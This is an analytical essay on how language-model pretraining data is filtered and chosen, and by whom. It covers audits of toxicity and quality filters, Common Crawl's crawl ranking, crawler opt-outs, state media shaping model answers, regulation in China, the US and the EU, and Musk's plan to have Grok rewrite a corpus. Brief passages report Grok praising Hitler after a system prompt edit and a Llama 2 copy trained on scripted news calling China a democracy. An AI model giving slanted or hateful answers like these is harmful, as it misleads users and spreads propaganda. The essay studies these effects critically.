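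Several results suggest that the filters don't simply reward status. All of them favoured individuals' pages over those of organisations, which presumably have more money for editors. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, and only a small one between scores and the prestige of an occupation. For the quality classifiers, a site's topic generally mattered more than who or where its owner was. The quilter still loses her page, but a developer could address that by adding pages on crafts to the classifier's examples of good text. These percentages don't measure the losses in any actual corpus, because the researchers chose the top and bottom tenths as cutoffs and a real pipeline applies several filters in a row.

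### Can the audits tell whose writing it is?

The dialect figures for C4 depend on a program trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) checked its labels as part of a study of what they call African American Language. Three annotators, all native speakers with a background in linguistics, read 1,054 texts from C4 that the program had labelled as African American. The annotators found features of the language in 44.7% of the texts to which the program had assigned a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it had assigned more than 90%. Many of the texts were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne.

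So the 42% removal rate that Dodge and colleagues reported applies to a category in which native speakers would recognise less than half of the texts. A weaker version of the finding still holds. Deas and colleagues used a different program to look for grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and all of them were rarer in C4 after the blocklist was applied. They also found that the blocklist partly worked, since it lowered the proportion of texts that annotators thought inappropriate or stereotyping, although the annotators hardly agreed with each other on those two judgements.

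The team then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters over web text from a lightly filtered corpus. Thirteen gave lower average scores to text labelled African American than to text labelled White Mainstream English. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because the labels came from the same tweet-trained program, and annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of its C4 labels at that level of certainty. The White Mainstream texts were also about 50% longer, and both Gururangan et al. and Lucy et al. had found that longer documents tend to score higher, so length may explain some of the gap.

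A second test used text of known origin: hip-hop lyrics, tweets, and transcripts of conversations between African American speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. Transcripts like these are rare on the web, and Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Even without filters, much of the apparent African American Language in a corpus could be song lyrics, or advertising in which companies imitate the language.

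In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues looked at who a text mentions, which is easier to establish than who wrote it. They ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a place of origin. The filters were a list of slurs, the list of sexual vocabulary used for C4, and two classifiers for toxic or hateful text. The guardrails were models that block harmful requests or answers once a language model is in use.

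| Group mentioned | C4's sexual vocabulary list | Dolma toxicity classifier | Llama Guard (Meta's guardrail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% |

The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged, but Stranisci and colleagues calculated these shares only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The rates therefore measure how much of a group's flagged text each filter caught, and can't tell us how often the group's sentences were flagged overall. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention group A and 1,000 mention group B. The filters flag 100 of A's sentences, 80 of them because of the word list, and 200 of B's, 100 of them because of the word list. The word list's rate is then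 80% for A and 50% for B, even though it caught more of B's sentences.

The figures don't fit that description either. If every sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates should add up to at least 100% for each group, but they add up to about 77% for cisgender people and for men. The flagged and unflagged sets together also contain 329,869 sentences, while the paper gives a total of 308,308. Until it is clear which sentences the percentages refer to, they can't be read as each group's risk of removal.

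The figure for Central Americans may be an artefact of the word list. The sexual vocabulary list caught nearly all the sentences mentioning them, while the two classifiers caught 8.1% and 0.4%. Two of the guardrails also flagged nearly all of these sentences, so many of the sentences may really have been sexual. Pornographic listings often use a nationality as a search term, and a batch of them would produce this pattern. The figure would then reflect how the web sexualises Central American women, and would not show that filters remove ordinary writing about Central America.

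Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the rate for typical flagged text is probably lower. The students agreed with each other only moderately, and their reasons show why. They wanted some advertisements for sex work removed because they objectified women, and others kept because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. An easier case was a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier flagged and one student wanted to keep for people who have warts.

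### A filter that also marked the exam

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that has scored text for "toxicity" since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training data with it.

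In an early test of its own, Jigsaw found that the service rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later researchers found that it flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often and missed a lot of hatred directed at minorities. It gave one abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

Suppose a developer removes everything Perspective scores as toxic, trains a model on the rest, and uses Perspective to grade the model's output. The filter has removed harmless writing by gay men, so the model learns less about how they write. The evaluation can't reveal this loss, and the model's toxicity score improves if it rarely produces such writing. Hateful text that Perspective misses stays in the corpus, and if the model repeats it, Perspective misses it again. Someone who checked the model with a different tool or with human readers might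 notice both errors.

Perspective's scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the service, and it did not number the versions. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a public benchmark. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the original measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying its errors. They point out that Perspective looks especially bad partly because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their own services.

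### Do developers need to filter at all?

There are good reasons to filter. The web contains a great deal of hate speech and pornography, and earlier research summarised by Stranisci and colleagues found that removing toxic text makes a model's output safer but somewhat lowers its test scores. However, Tice and colleagues cite a finding that early exposure to toxic text can make a model easier to correct later.

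Developers also have legal reasons to care about harmful text. Hartmann and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act and the UK's Online Safety Act all impose duties that depend on someone being able to measure it. This is a strong argument for measuring harm reliably, but a weaker one for deleting any particular page from a training corpus.

Filtering out people's writing doesn't always hurt them. Lucy and colleagues note that some authors would rather not have their work used for training. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in mainstream English, though these users still need chatbots to understand them.

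The usual technical argument for filtering is efficiency. In the Dolma team's tests, a model with 1.2 billion parameters did better when trained on filtered web text than on unfiltered text. But strict filters can leave too little to train on. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) write in *Nemotron-CC* that removing 90% of the data from two popular corpora produced large gains on tests but made the corpora less suitable for long training runs, such as the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1. Their team at Nvidia therefore relied less on rules about form and combined several classifiers.

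The efficiency argument weakens as computing power grows, because the larger models in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026) eventually did best on unfiltered text. For the paper, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the loosest keeping about half the text and the strictest 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, looked unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on the four looser versions. A sufficiently large model improved even when the researchers added web pages with all the words in random order.

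Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that has to learn several unrelated kinds of text. If it can represent only r patterns, its lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

where each σ measures the importance of a pattern, from the most important down. The sum covers the patterns the model has no room for. A small model that spends its room on junk has less left for useful text. Once r is large enough to cover every pattern, the sum is zero and the junk costs nothing. False statements that look like true ones would still do damage, because the model could not separate the two. In a brief check of Common Crawl on subjects such as astronomy and genetics, the researchers found at least ten times as many documents that supported the right answer to a question as documents that contradicted it.

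The result is far from current practice. As the pool of text grew, the unfiltered version needed more computing power to outperform the filtered one. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to a crawl of 240 trillion, and estimate that training on everything would overtake one standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

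For now, a developer can truthfully say that filtering gives it a better model for its money, but not that the discarded text is useless or that a good model requires removing it. If the developer filters because its budget is limited, it still has to explain why it spent that budget on text that resembles pages linked from Reddit or chatbot answers rather than on something else.

Mohri and colleagues measured success mainly by how well each model predicted text from C4 and two other corpora, one of educational web pages and one of synthetic text. All three consist of the kind of text that filters keep or that developers generate, and a blocklist had already removed pages from C4. Unfiltered text gave better results even though this test should have favoured the filters. But the test doesn't measure whether the larger models got better at understanding the people whose writing filters tend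 to remove. The researchers also did not measure toxic output, so the safety argument for toxicity filters needs separate evidence.

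## Who makes the choices?

Many of the developers who used these filters did not write them. Google borrowed the word list it used to filter C4, and dozens of teams relied on Perspective API. Many people therefore help choose a model's training data, including some who weren't thinking about language models when they made their decisions.

### What Common Crawl collects

Common Crawl usually makes the earliest choices. For *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla study, Baack (2024) interviewed the organisation's director and its main engineer. He also examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023, and found that at least 30 were trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search engines had. It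 had three employees when Baack did his research.

The crawler can't visit everything, so a program ranks web domains by a measure called harmonic centrality. In simplified form, the score of a domain x is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where the sum runs over all other domains y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain from which no chain of links leads to x adds nothing. Suppose two sites link to the village clinic, ten others link to those two, and nobody links to the ten. The clinic scores 2 × 1 + 10 × ½ = 7. A newspaper with direct links from 10,000 sites scores at least 10,000. The score affects whether the crawler visits a domain at all and how many of its pages it takes. The program adds points for pages that the crawler hasn't fetched for some time, then adjusts the pass mark until the crawl has the planned size.

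Common Crawl preferred this ranking to one like Google's PageRank, in which a link from an important site counts for more, because it seemed better at keeping out spam. That is a reasonable engineering reason, but Baack points out that the ranking makes sites from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included, since fewer people link to them. The crawler also works from servers in the United States, so a site that offers several languages may give it the English version.

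Common Crawl's staff curate the archive as little as they can. They leave hate speech in because somebody may want to study it, and they intervene by hand only against spam. The director told Baack that people who want to change what a language model does should act at the point of use, not when the crawler collects the page. This leaves the judgement to developers, but Baack found that they rarely discussed the archive's gaps and that some treated it as if it were the whole internet.

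Some of this has changed since 2024, but harmonic centrality still sets the crawler's priorities, according to *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026), a guide for website owners. Common Crawl has written that the crawler also uses PageRank. The crawls have shrunk from the three to five billion pages each that Baack reported to 2.10 billion in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026). Of those pages, 479 million had addresses that the crawler had never visited, so more than three quarters were repeat visits, compared with about half in Baack's study. Burns puts the English share of a recent crawl at about 41%. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2026), names languages that large web datasets overlook as a growing part of the work.

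The organisation's funding has changed too. Elbaz's family foundation paid for nearly everything for 15 years, but in 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each. That figure comes from PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a trade-press summary of an investigation by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) replied that such gifts cover a small fraction of costs and that no donor controls what Common Crawl collects or removes. PPC Land mentions no case of a donor controlling either.

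Publishers have a better-supported complaint. Several asked Common Crawl to delete their articles, and it told some of them in successive emails that the work was 50%, 70% and then 80% complete. Reisner found many of these articles still in the archive, where no content file appeared to have changed since 2016. Skrenta answers that nobody can edit the archive's files without breaking them, so Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides the old copies from its search tools. But developers can get the old copies without those tools. The Olmo team used crawls going back to 2013, so a publisher who withdrew in 2023 could still have supplied ten years of text.

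### Corpora, graders and tests that others reuse

Most of the developers in Baack's sample who used Common Crawl took a version that somebody else had filtered, most often C4 or the one in *The Pile*. The makers of those corpora had built them for their own models, and Baack found that they did not revise their filters in response to criticism. Search Engine Journal describes the same process for newer corpora such as FineWeb and Nvidia's Nemotron set, where each step starts with only what the previous one kept.

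Developers can inherit choices from people with different aims. RefinedWeb, one of the two corpora from which the Olmo team took its banned address terms, combined keywords with a list of 4.6 million web addresses from the University of Toulouse. The university keeps that list mainly to regulate internet use in schools. Excluding pages that pupils shouldn't see in class is defensible for a school, but it isn't obviously right for a corpus used to train a model that will answer adults' medical questions.

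Developers now use language models to grade some pretraining data. For FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 corpus, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 grade several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades. Llama 3's grades therefore influenced which pages were kept in a corpus that other people use to train their models.

A smaller case from 2026 shows how such a grader's choices can differ from people's. The Qatar Computing Research Institute donated a list of 30,000 domains from the Arabic-speaking world as starting points for future crawls. Ten native speakers had rated each domain's quality from a sample of 20 articles, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had rated pages from the same domains. Common Crawl compared the two sets of ratings and found that GPT-4o accepted 95.7% of the domains that people had rated high quality and rejected 93.6% of those that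 people wanted to discard. But it rejected a larger share of the medium-quality domains (28.9%) than of the low-quality ones (23.4%).

To be cautious, Common Crawl dropped every domain that GPT-4o had rejected, whatever the human rating, along with those that people had rated low or worse. GPT-4o's rejections therefore removed more than a quarter of the domains that Arabic speakers had found acceptable but imperfect. After further checks, 18,200 domains remained. The crawler may still reach the others through links, and the project as a whole should increase the amount of Arabic in the archive. But a donor who asks why a domain is missing might learn only that a commercial model rated a few of its pages poorly.

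Developers choose filters by their effect on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. *DataComp-LM*, for example, chose its classifier by test scores. The people who wrote the test questions therefore had a say in what later models would read. If no question depends on knowing about quilts, a filter can remove every page written by quilters without lowering the scores. Similarly, in the comparison by Li and colleagues, average scores hardly changed when one extractor deleted tables.

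Benchmarks also discourage developers from trying a different source. BigScience, an international project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022, added filtered Common Crawl text to its carefully chosen sources. According to Baack, the team feared that leaving it out would invalidate comparisons with earlier models.

### Site owners who refuse

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked which news sites use robots.txt to keep AI crawlers out. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation, to separate reputable sites from misinformation sites. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the 3,179 reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the 493 misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

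If a developer left out every site that bans at least one AI crawler, the sample would fall from 6.4 reputable sites for each misinformation site to 2.8, even though no one at the developer would have chosen that change.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites in robots.txt probably overstates the difference in what crawlers can get. Some sites block crawlers at the server without listing the block in robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested two Anthropic crawler names and found that 9.8% of misinformation sites and 16.9% of reputable sites blocked both this way. Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary, old archives still contain pages that owners now block, and a developer can buy a licence from a newspaper that blocks its crawler.

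Many other owners also refuse. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by a standards body for the news industry, reports that 41.3% of the sites it checked block Common Crawl. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found that the share of its customers' sites reached by OpenAI's crawler fell from 35.46% to 28.97% in a year, as more customers blocked the crawler.

Sometimes the owner hasn't decided whether to allow crawlers. Fernandez (2026), in *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, writes that Cloudflare, an American network company, has blocked AI crawlers by default on every new domain since July 2025. Burns warns that defaults like this can shut out crawlers without the owner's knowledge. If the clinic set up its website last year, Cloudflare's default may have kept its breastfeeding advice out of the archive, even if the clinic would have been glad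 to share it.

Developers choose how far to extend a website's refusal to be crawled. For *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss open model, the team checked which sites now block popular AI crawlers and removed their pages from older crawls too. English text lost more tokens than text in other languages. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that models with 1.5 billion parameters learned general knowledge about equally well whether or not their training data respected such refusals, but that leaving out major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research. Models with similar general knowledge may still absorb different values, because they could learn the same facts about an election from very different newspapers.

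### Data teams and owners

Developers still hold most of the power, because they can reject a borrowed corpus, retrain a classifier or pay for text that the open web lacks. Data teams make many of these decisions in their daily work, as the Olmo team did when it decided on thresholds, tests and whose model should write synthetic text.

Executives set the budget and decide how much legal risk to accept, which can matter more than any threshold. The public rarely sees these decisions, but one came out in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit in which authors accused Meta of infringing their copyright. According to an internal memo quoted in court filings, Meta's AI group received approval to use LibGen, a library of pirated books, for Llama 3 after an "escalation to MZ" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive).

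On 21 June 2025 Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, wrote on X that xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. He also asked his followers to send in "divisive facts" for Grok's training. Using a model to rewrite training text is an ordinary technique, which the Olmo team also applied to web pages, but it is less common for an owner to propose rewriting everything and to make himself, in effect, the judge of what counts as an error.

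It isn't clear whether xAI carried out the plan. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model card lists the training data as public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and "internally generated data". That last category could cover a rewritten corpus or a few synthetic mathematics problems. In October xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. It resembles what Musk had described, but its publication doesn't show that xAI trained a model on it.

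*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors, concludes from press reports that the visible shifts in Grok's politics apparently came from edits to its system prompt. One edit added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok went on to praise Hitler. Ball and Hackemann note that changing a system prompt takes almost no resources, while a new pretraining run takes enormous computing power and expert staff. An owner in a hurry will usually edit the prompt. Musk's statement is therefore good evidence that an owner may want to rewrite a corpus to his taste, but not that one has done so.

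### When a government writes the web

A government can influence a model without speaking to its developer, by publishing large amounts of its own text online. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They focused on China and collected two kinds of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a government script, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

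| Study | What the researchers did | Result | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked for wording from the articles in CulturaX, an open corpus | 1.64% of Chinese documents matched | The text is in open training data |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from the articles | Models completed 3% to almost 10% | They had probably seen such text |
| 3 | Trained Llama 2 further on scripted articles | After 6,400 documents, more pro-government answers than before in nearly 80% of comparisons | Cause and effect, in this model |
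| 4 | Asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English | Human raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons | Answers depend on language, for whatever reason |
| 5 | Repeated the comparison with real users' questions | Chinese-language answers were again more favourable | The pattern reaches ordinary users |
| 6 | Compared answers in English and the national language for 37 countries | Less press freedom went with more pro-government answers in the national language | A correlation |

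The 1.64% in the first study comes to 3.1 million documents. For documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Waight and colleagues say there were 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares copied wording with pages from one website. When they searched for Wikipedia wording in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still large. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer that blocked Chinese state media websites would therefore miss most of this text, because other sites have copied it.

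Only the third study changed the training data and measured the effect. Waight and colleagues chose the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 because it had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 documents of scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general Chinese web text. They then gave every copy the same English instruction training. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 political questions with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction training.

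All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news did so most. This comparison matters more than the 80% figure because it separates the effect of the government's scripts from the effect of training on Chinese text. The change also persisted after the instruction training. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web text answered yes, but the copy trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

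The new answer was the more favourable of the two in about 80% of comparisons, which doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were propaganda, since a slightly warmer tone would be enough to count. The set-up probably exaggerated the effect, because the model had little other Chinese text and saw the state's articles near the end of training. Waight and colleagues describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, and say they can't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

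The studies of commercial models provide only correlational evidence about state media. In the fourth study, nine research assistants judged pairs of answers without knowing which language each had come from. On questions that weren't about China, they preferred the Chinese-language answer 52.8% of the time, close to chance, so a generally more positive tone in Chinese can't explain the result. But people who write in Chinese may think better of China for their own reasons, and censors also delete criticism, which would make the remaining text more favorable even if the government wrote none of it.

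For the sixth study, the team chose countries with at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media would dominate text in that language. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language. However, countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, including how much their citizens publish online. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the results of all six. The third study makes that argument fairly convincing for China, but for the other countries they have only the correlation, without a matching experiment.

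Most of the audits used models from 2024 or earlier, so the team has repeated several of the studies online with current models. The rerun of *Cross-National Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and shows the same pattern. The correlation between a country's press freedom and the favourability of answers in its language is −0.89. Unlike the paper, the rerun leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. This could matter for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that refused 33.6% of the questions, but would matter little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5%.

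*Memorization Evidence*, the rerun of the second study, reports that newer models also complete more of the state's phrases from memory. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the researchers told only the new models to continue the text without comment. But two years of development have evidently not removed the pattern, and the larger models in the original fourth study showed it more strongly than the smaller ones.

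State media can influence a model without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intending it. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been indirect and probably unintentional, but they worry that governments will now seek it deliberately. State outlets often publish without a paywall, while many independent newspapers charge readers and block crawlers. Newspapers that block crawlers to protect their income may therefore leave state outlets with a larger share of the training data.

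### When a government writes the rules

China also regulates training data directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the subversion of state power. Article 7 explicitly covers pretraining and requires developers to use data from lawful sources and take steps to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there.

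A technical document of February 2024, which the government later turned into a national standard, requires developers to assess each source before collecting from it and bars them from using a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy". Subversion and harm to the national image are near the top of the list of such content, which also includes pornography and ethnic hatred. Developers must then have people check at least 4,000 random items from the finished corpus, and at least 96% must pass. Under the 5% rule, if censors would object to 6% of a newspaper's articles, a developer can't use any of them, including the football reports.

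According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, Chinese developers begin by filtering out "problematic" text and building a database of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Most of the other controls in these reports, such as test questions and lists of prompts that a model must refuse, come after pretraining. In the *Nature* paper, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions. That comparison can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of later training.

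Under Article 19 of the measures, developers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data when regulators ask, and regulators can impose penalties. This fits Bovens's definition of accountability fairly completely, but whether accountability leads to good choices depends on the forum to which developers answer. Here the forum is a government protecting itself from criticism, so the system is also one of censorship.

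The United States government has used its power as a customer to influence the values in language models. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in the outputs, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such ideology, and that choice is itself political.

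The order sets no rules for the sources or filters used in pretraining, and it lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing information such as the system prompt, specifications and evaluations. It could affect the corpus only indirectly. A developer that chose its sources to push an ideology would presumably be encoding a judgement on purpose, but one whose classifier happened to favour some political writing would not. Commercial pressure may influence developers beyond what the order's text requires. Ball and Hackemann suggest that companies may apply the strictest government's rules to all their users because separate models for each market are expensive, and the same reasoning would apply to the requirements of a large American customer.

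### Do better filters help censors?

Ball and Hackemann warn AI safety researchers that a method for removing bomb-making instructions can also remove the Tiananmen Square massacre, because it works the same way whatever its user wants removed. They consider filtering pretraining data the hardest kind of control to misuse, but also the deepest. If a fact is missing from pretraining, the model can't supply it unless someone provides it later. By contrast, when a chatbot refuses a question, the user at least learns that it won't discuss something.

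The best reply is that censors don't need this research. A government can ban foreign models altogether, as China has done, and keyword lists are older than language models. Abandoning the research would therefore do little to hinder censors, but would deprive everyone else of methods that also help keep models from assisting criminals or encouraging suicide. Ball and Hackemann largely accept this, and they don't want the research to stop. They ask for independent audits, competition between models, and more candour from researchers about misuse.

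The reply is weaker against a narrower version of their claim. A keyword list can remove pages that name a massacre, but it misses pages that allude to one, and it deletes official accounts along with critical ones. A classifier trained on examples can remove pages that express a particular point of view. Ball and Hackemann note that better language models are making such classifiers easier to build. Developers have good reasons to want that precision, such as keeping harmless pages about gay people or breastfeeding from being deleted, but it would also help a censor.

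Another objection is that courts in democracies would stop a government from abusing these tools. Ball and Hackemann agree that the American constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering that models be censored. But it doesn't restrain the owner of a private company, and they add that the First Amendment may to some extent protect an owner who slants his own model. Musk might therefore be within his rights if he had the corpus of human knowledge rewritten to his liking.

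## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Musk may be free to have a corpus rewritten to his taste, but xAI has to publish some account of the resulting model's training data if it offers the model in the European Union or California. The EU's AI Act, the more detailed of the two laws, applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the rules counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters can take that many operations, so the rules cover far more than the best-known chatbots.

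Article 53(1) gives these developers four duties, and only the last requires them to publish anything. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, they must (a) keep technical documentation for regulators, (b) give documentation to companies that build products on the model, (c) have a policy for complying with copyright law, and (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

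The Act doesn't define "sufficiently detailed". Recital 107, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles, comes closest to a definition. Under the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to enforce their rights, and it should take account of trade secrets. The recital explicitly mentions pretraining, and it gives as examples of suitable content a list of the main datasets and a narrative about the other sources. The law therefore already favoured disclosing sources over methods before the Commission had drafted anything.

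### The public summary

The European Commission published the template and its reasoning on 24 July 2025 in the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Developers must use the template, and their answers must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training.

In the opening part, the developer names itself and the model and states the size of the training data. For text, it chooses one of three ranges, which are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. BERT's 3 billion tokens and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion would both fall in the middle range. The developer also gives the latest date of collection, the general types of content (such as fiction, press articles and computer code) and the languages, with particular attention to the EU's official ones. It must describe regional or demographic characteristics only where the information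 is readily available, relevant and feasible to provide.

The longest part is about sources. The Commission requires the most detail about sources that are already public and the least about those a developer has paid for.

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights-holders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
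| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites crawled by or for the developer | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which of its services |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which models wrote it |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description in words |

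A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. A dataset is public if anyone can download it for free, though the Commission notes that it may still be under copyright. A pirate library such as LibGen would therefore seem to count as public, and a developer that relied on it heavily would have to name it.

The domain list is the most concrete part of the template. A developer must name the top 10% of the domains it crawled, so one that crawled ten million would have to name a million. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list covers only crawling done by the developer or on its behalf. Common Crawl's archive counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web pages from there could name the archive and list no domains.

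Developers rank the domains by how much they scraped from each, rather than how much they used in training. The list could include a site even if a quality classifier rejected nearly all its pages, and omit a site whose few pages the developer repeated seven times. The village clinic, with its few pages, would probably fall below the top tenth. It could ask the developer whether its pages were used, but the Commission only recommends that developers tell rights-holders whether they used content from a particular domain, and doesn't oblige them to.

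Developers who train on synthetic text must name the models that wrote it if those models are on the market, and must give some information about any that aren't. They don't have to say how much synthetic text they used or what it was for. Tice and colleagues trained one model on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI and another on synthetic documents about misbehaving AI. The two models could have had identical entries in this part of the template.

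The section on synthetic data also excludes the use of a model to "clean or enrich" data. Llama 3 graded web pages for FineWeb-Edu, which the section presumably wouldn't cover because the model selected pages rather than writing them. Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite its training text is harder to classify. It sounds like synthetic data, but xAI could try to argue that deleting errors is cleaning.

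The last part covers data processing and has two compulsory topics. First, developers must describe how they respected copyright owners' opt-outs from text mining. EU law generally lets developers mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. Second, they must give a general description of how they removed illegal content, for example with keywords, blacklists or classifiers. Here the template expressly excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model".

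### What a reader of the summary won't learn

Quality classifiers, rules about document length, and most blocklists are data selection practices in this sense. Nearly all pornography is legal, so a developer could use C4's word list without mentioning it under the heading of illegal content. Elsewhere in the notice, the Commission confirms that developers need not reveal the exact mix of their sources, and that it meant to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The template therefore does not require developers to publish filter thresholds, the weight given to each source, or the reasons for either.

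As a partial exception, a developer that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate its "general approach to selecting those parts". Almost everyone who trains on Common Crawl uses only part of it, so a generous reader could take this as a duty to describe the quality filters. But the rest of the notice would make that reading hard to enforce, and a developer could probably comply by writing that it had kept high-quality pages in English.

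Filtering is easier to trace when a developer uses a published corpus than when it filters the data itself. A developer that trains on C4 or FineWeb as published has to name the corpus, and anyone can look up how its makers filtered it. If the developer instead filters the raw archive in private, the summary shows only the raw archive.

The Commission says these omissions balance the public's rights against trade secrets. It required specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law, and it asked for very little about licensed data because the rights-holders already know what they licensed. Commercial developers also have reason to worry about competitors. Finding a good mixture of sources takes many experiments, and a rival who could read a developer's mixture would benefit from those experiments without having to run them.

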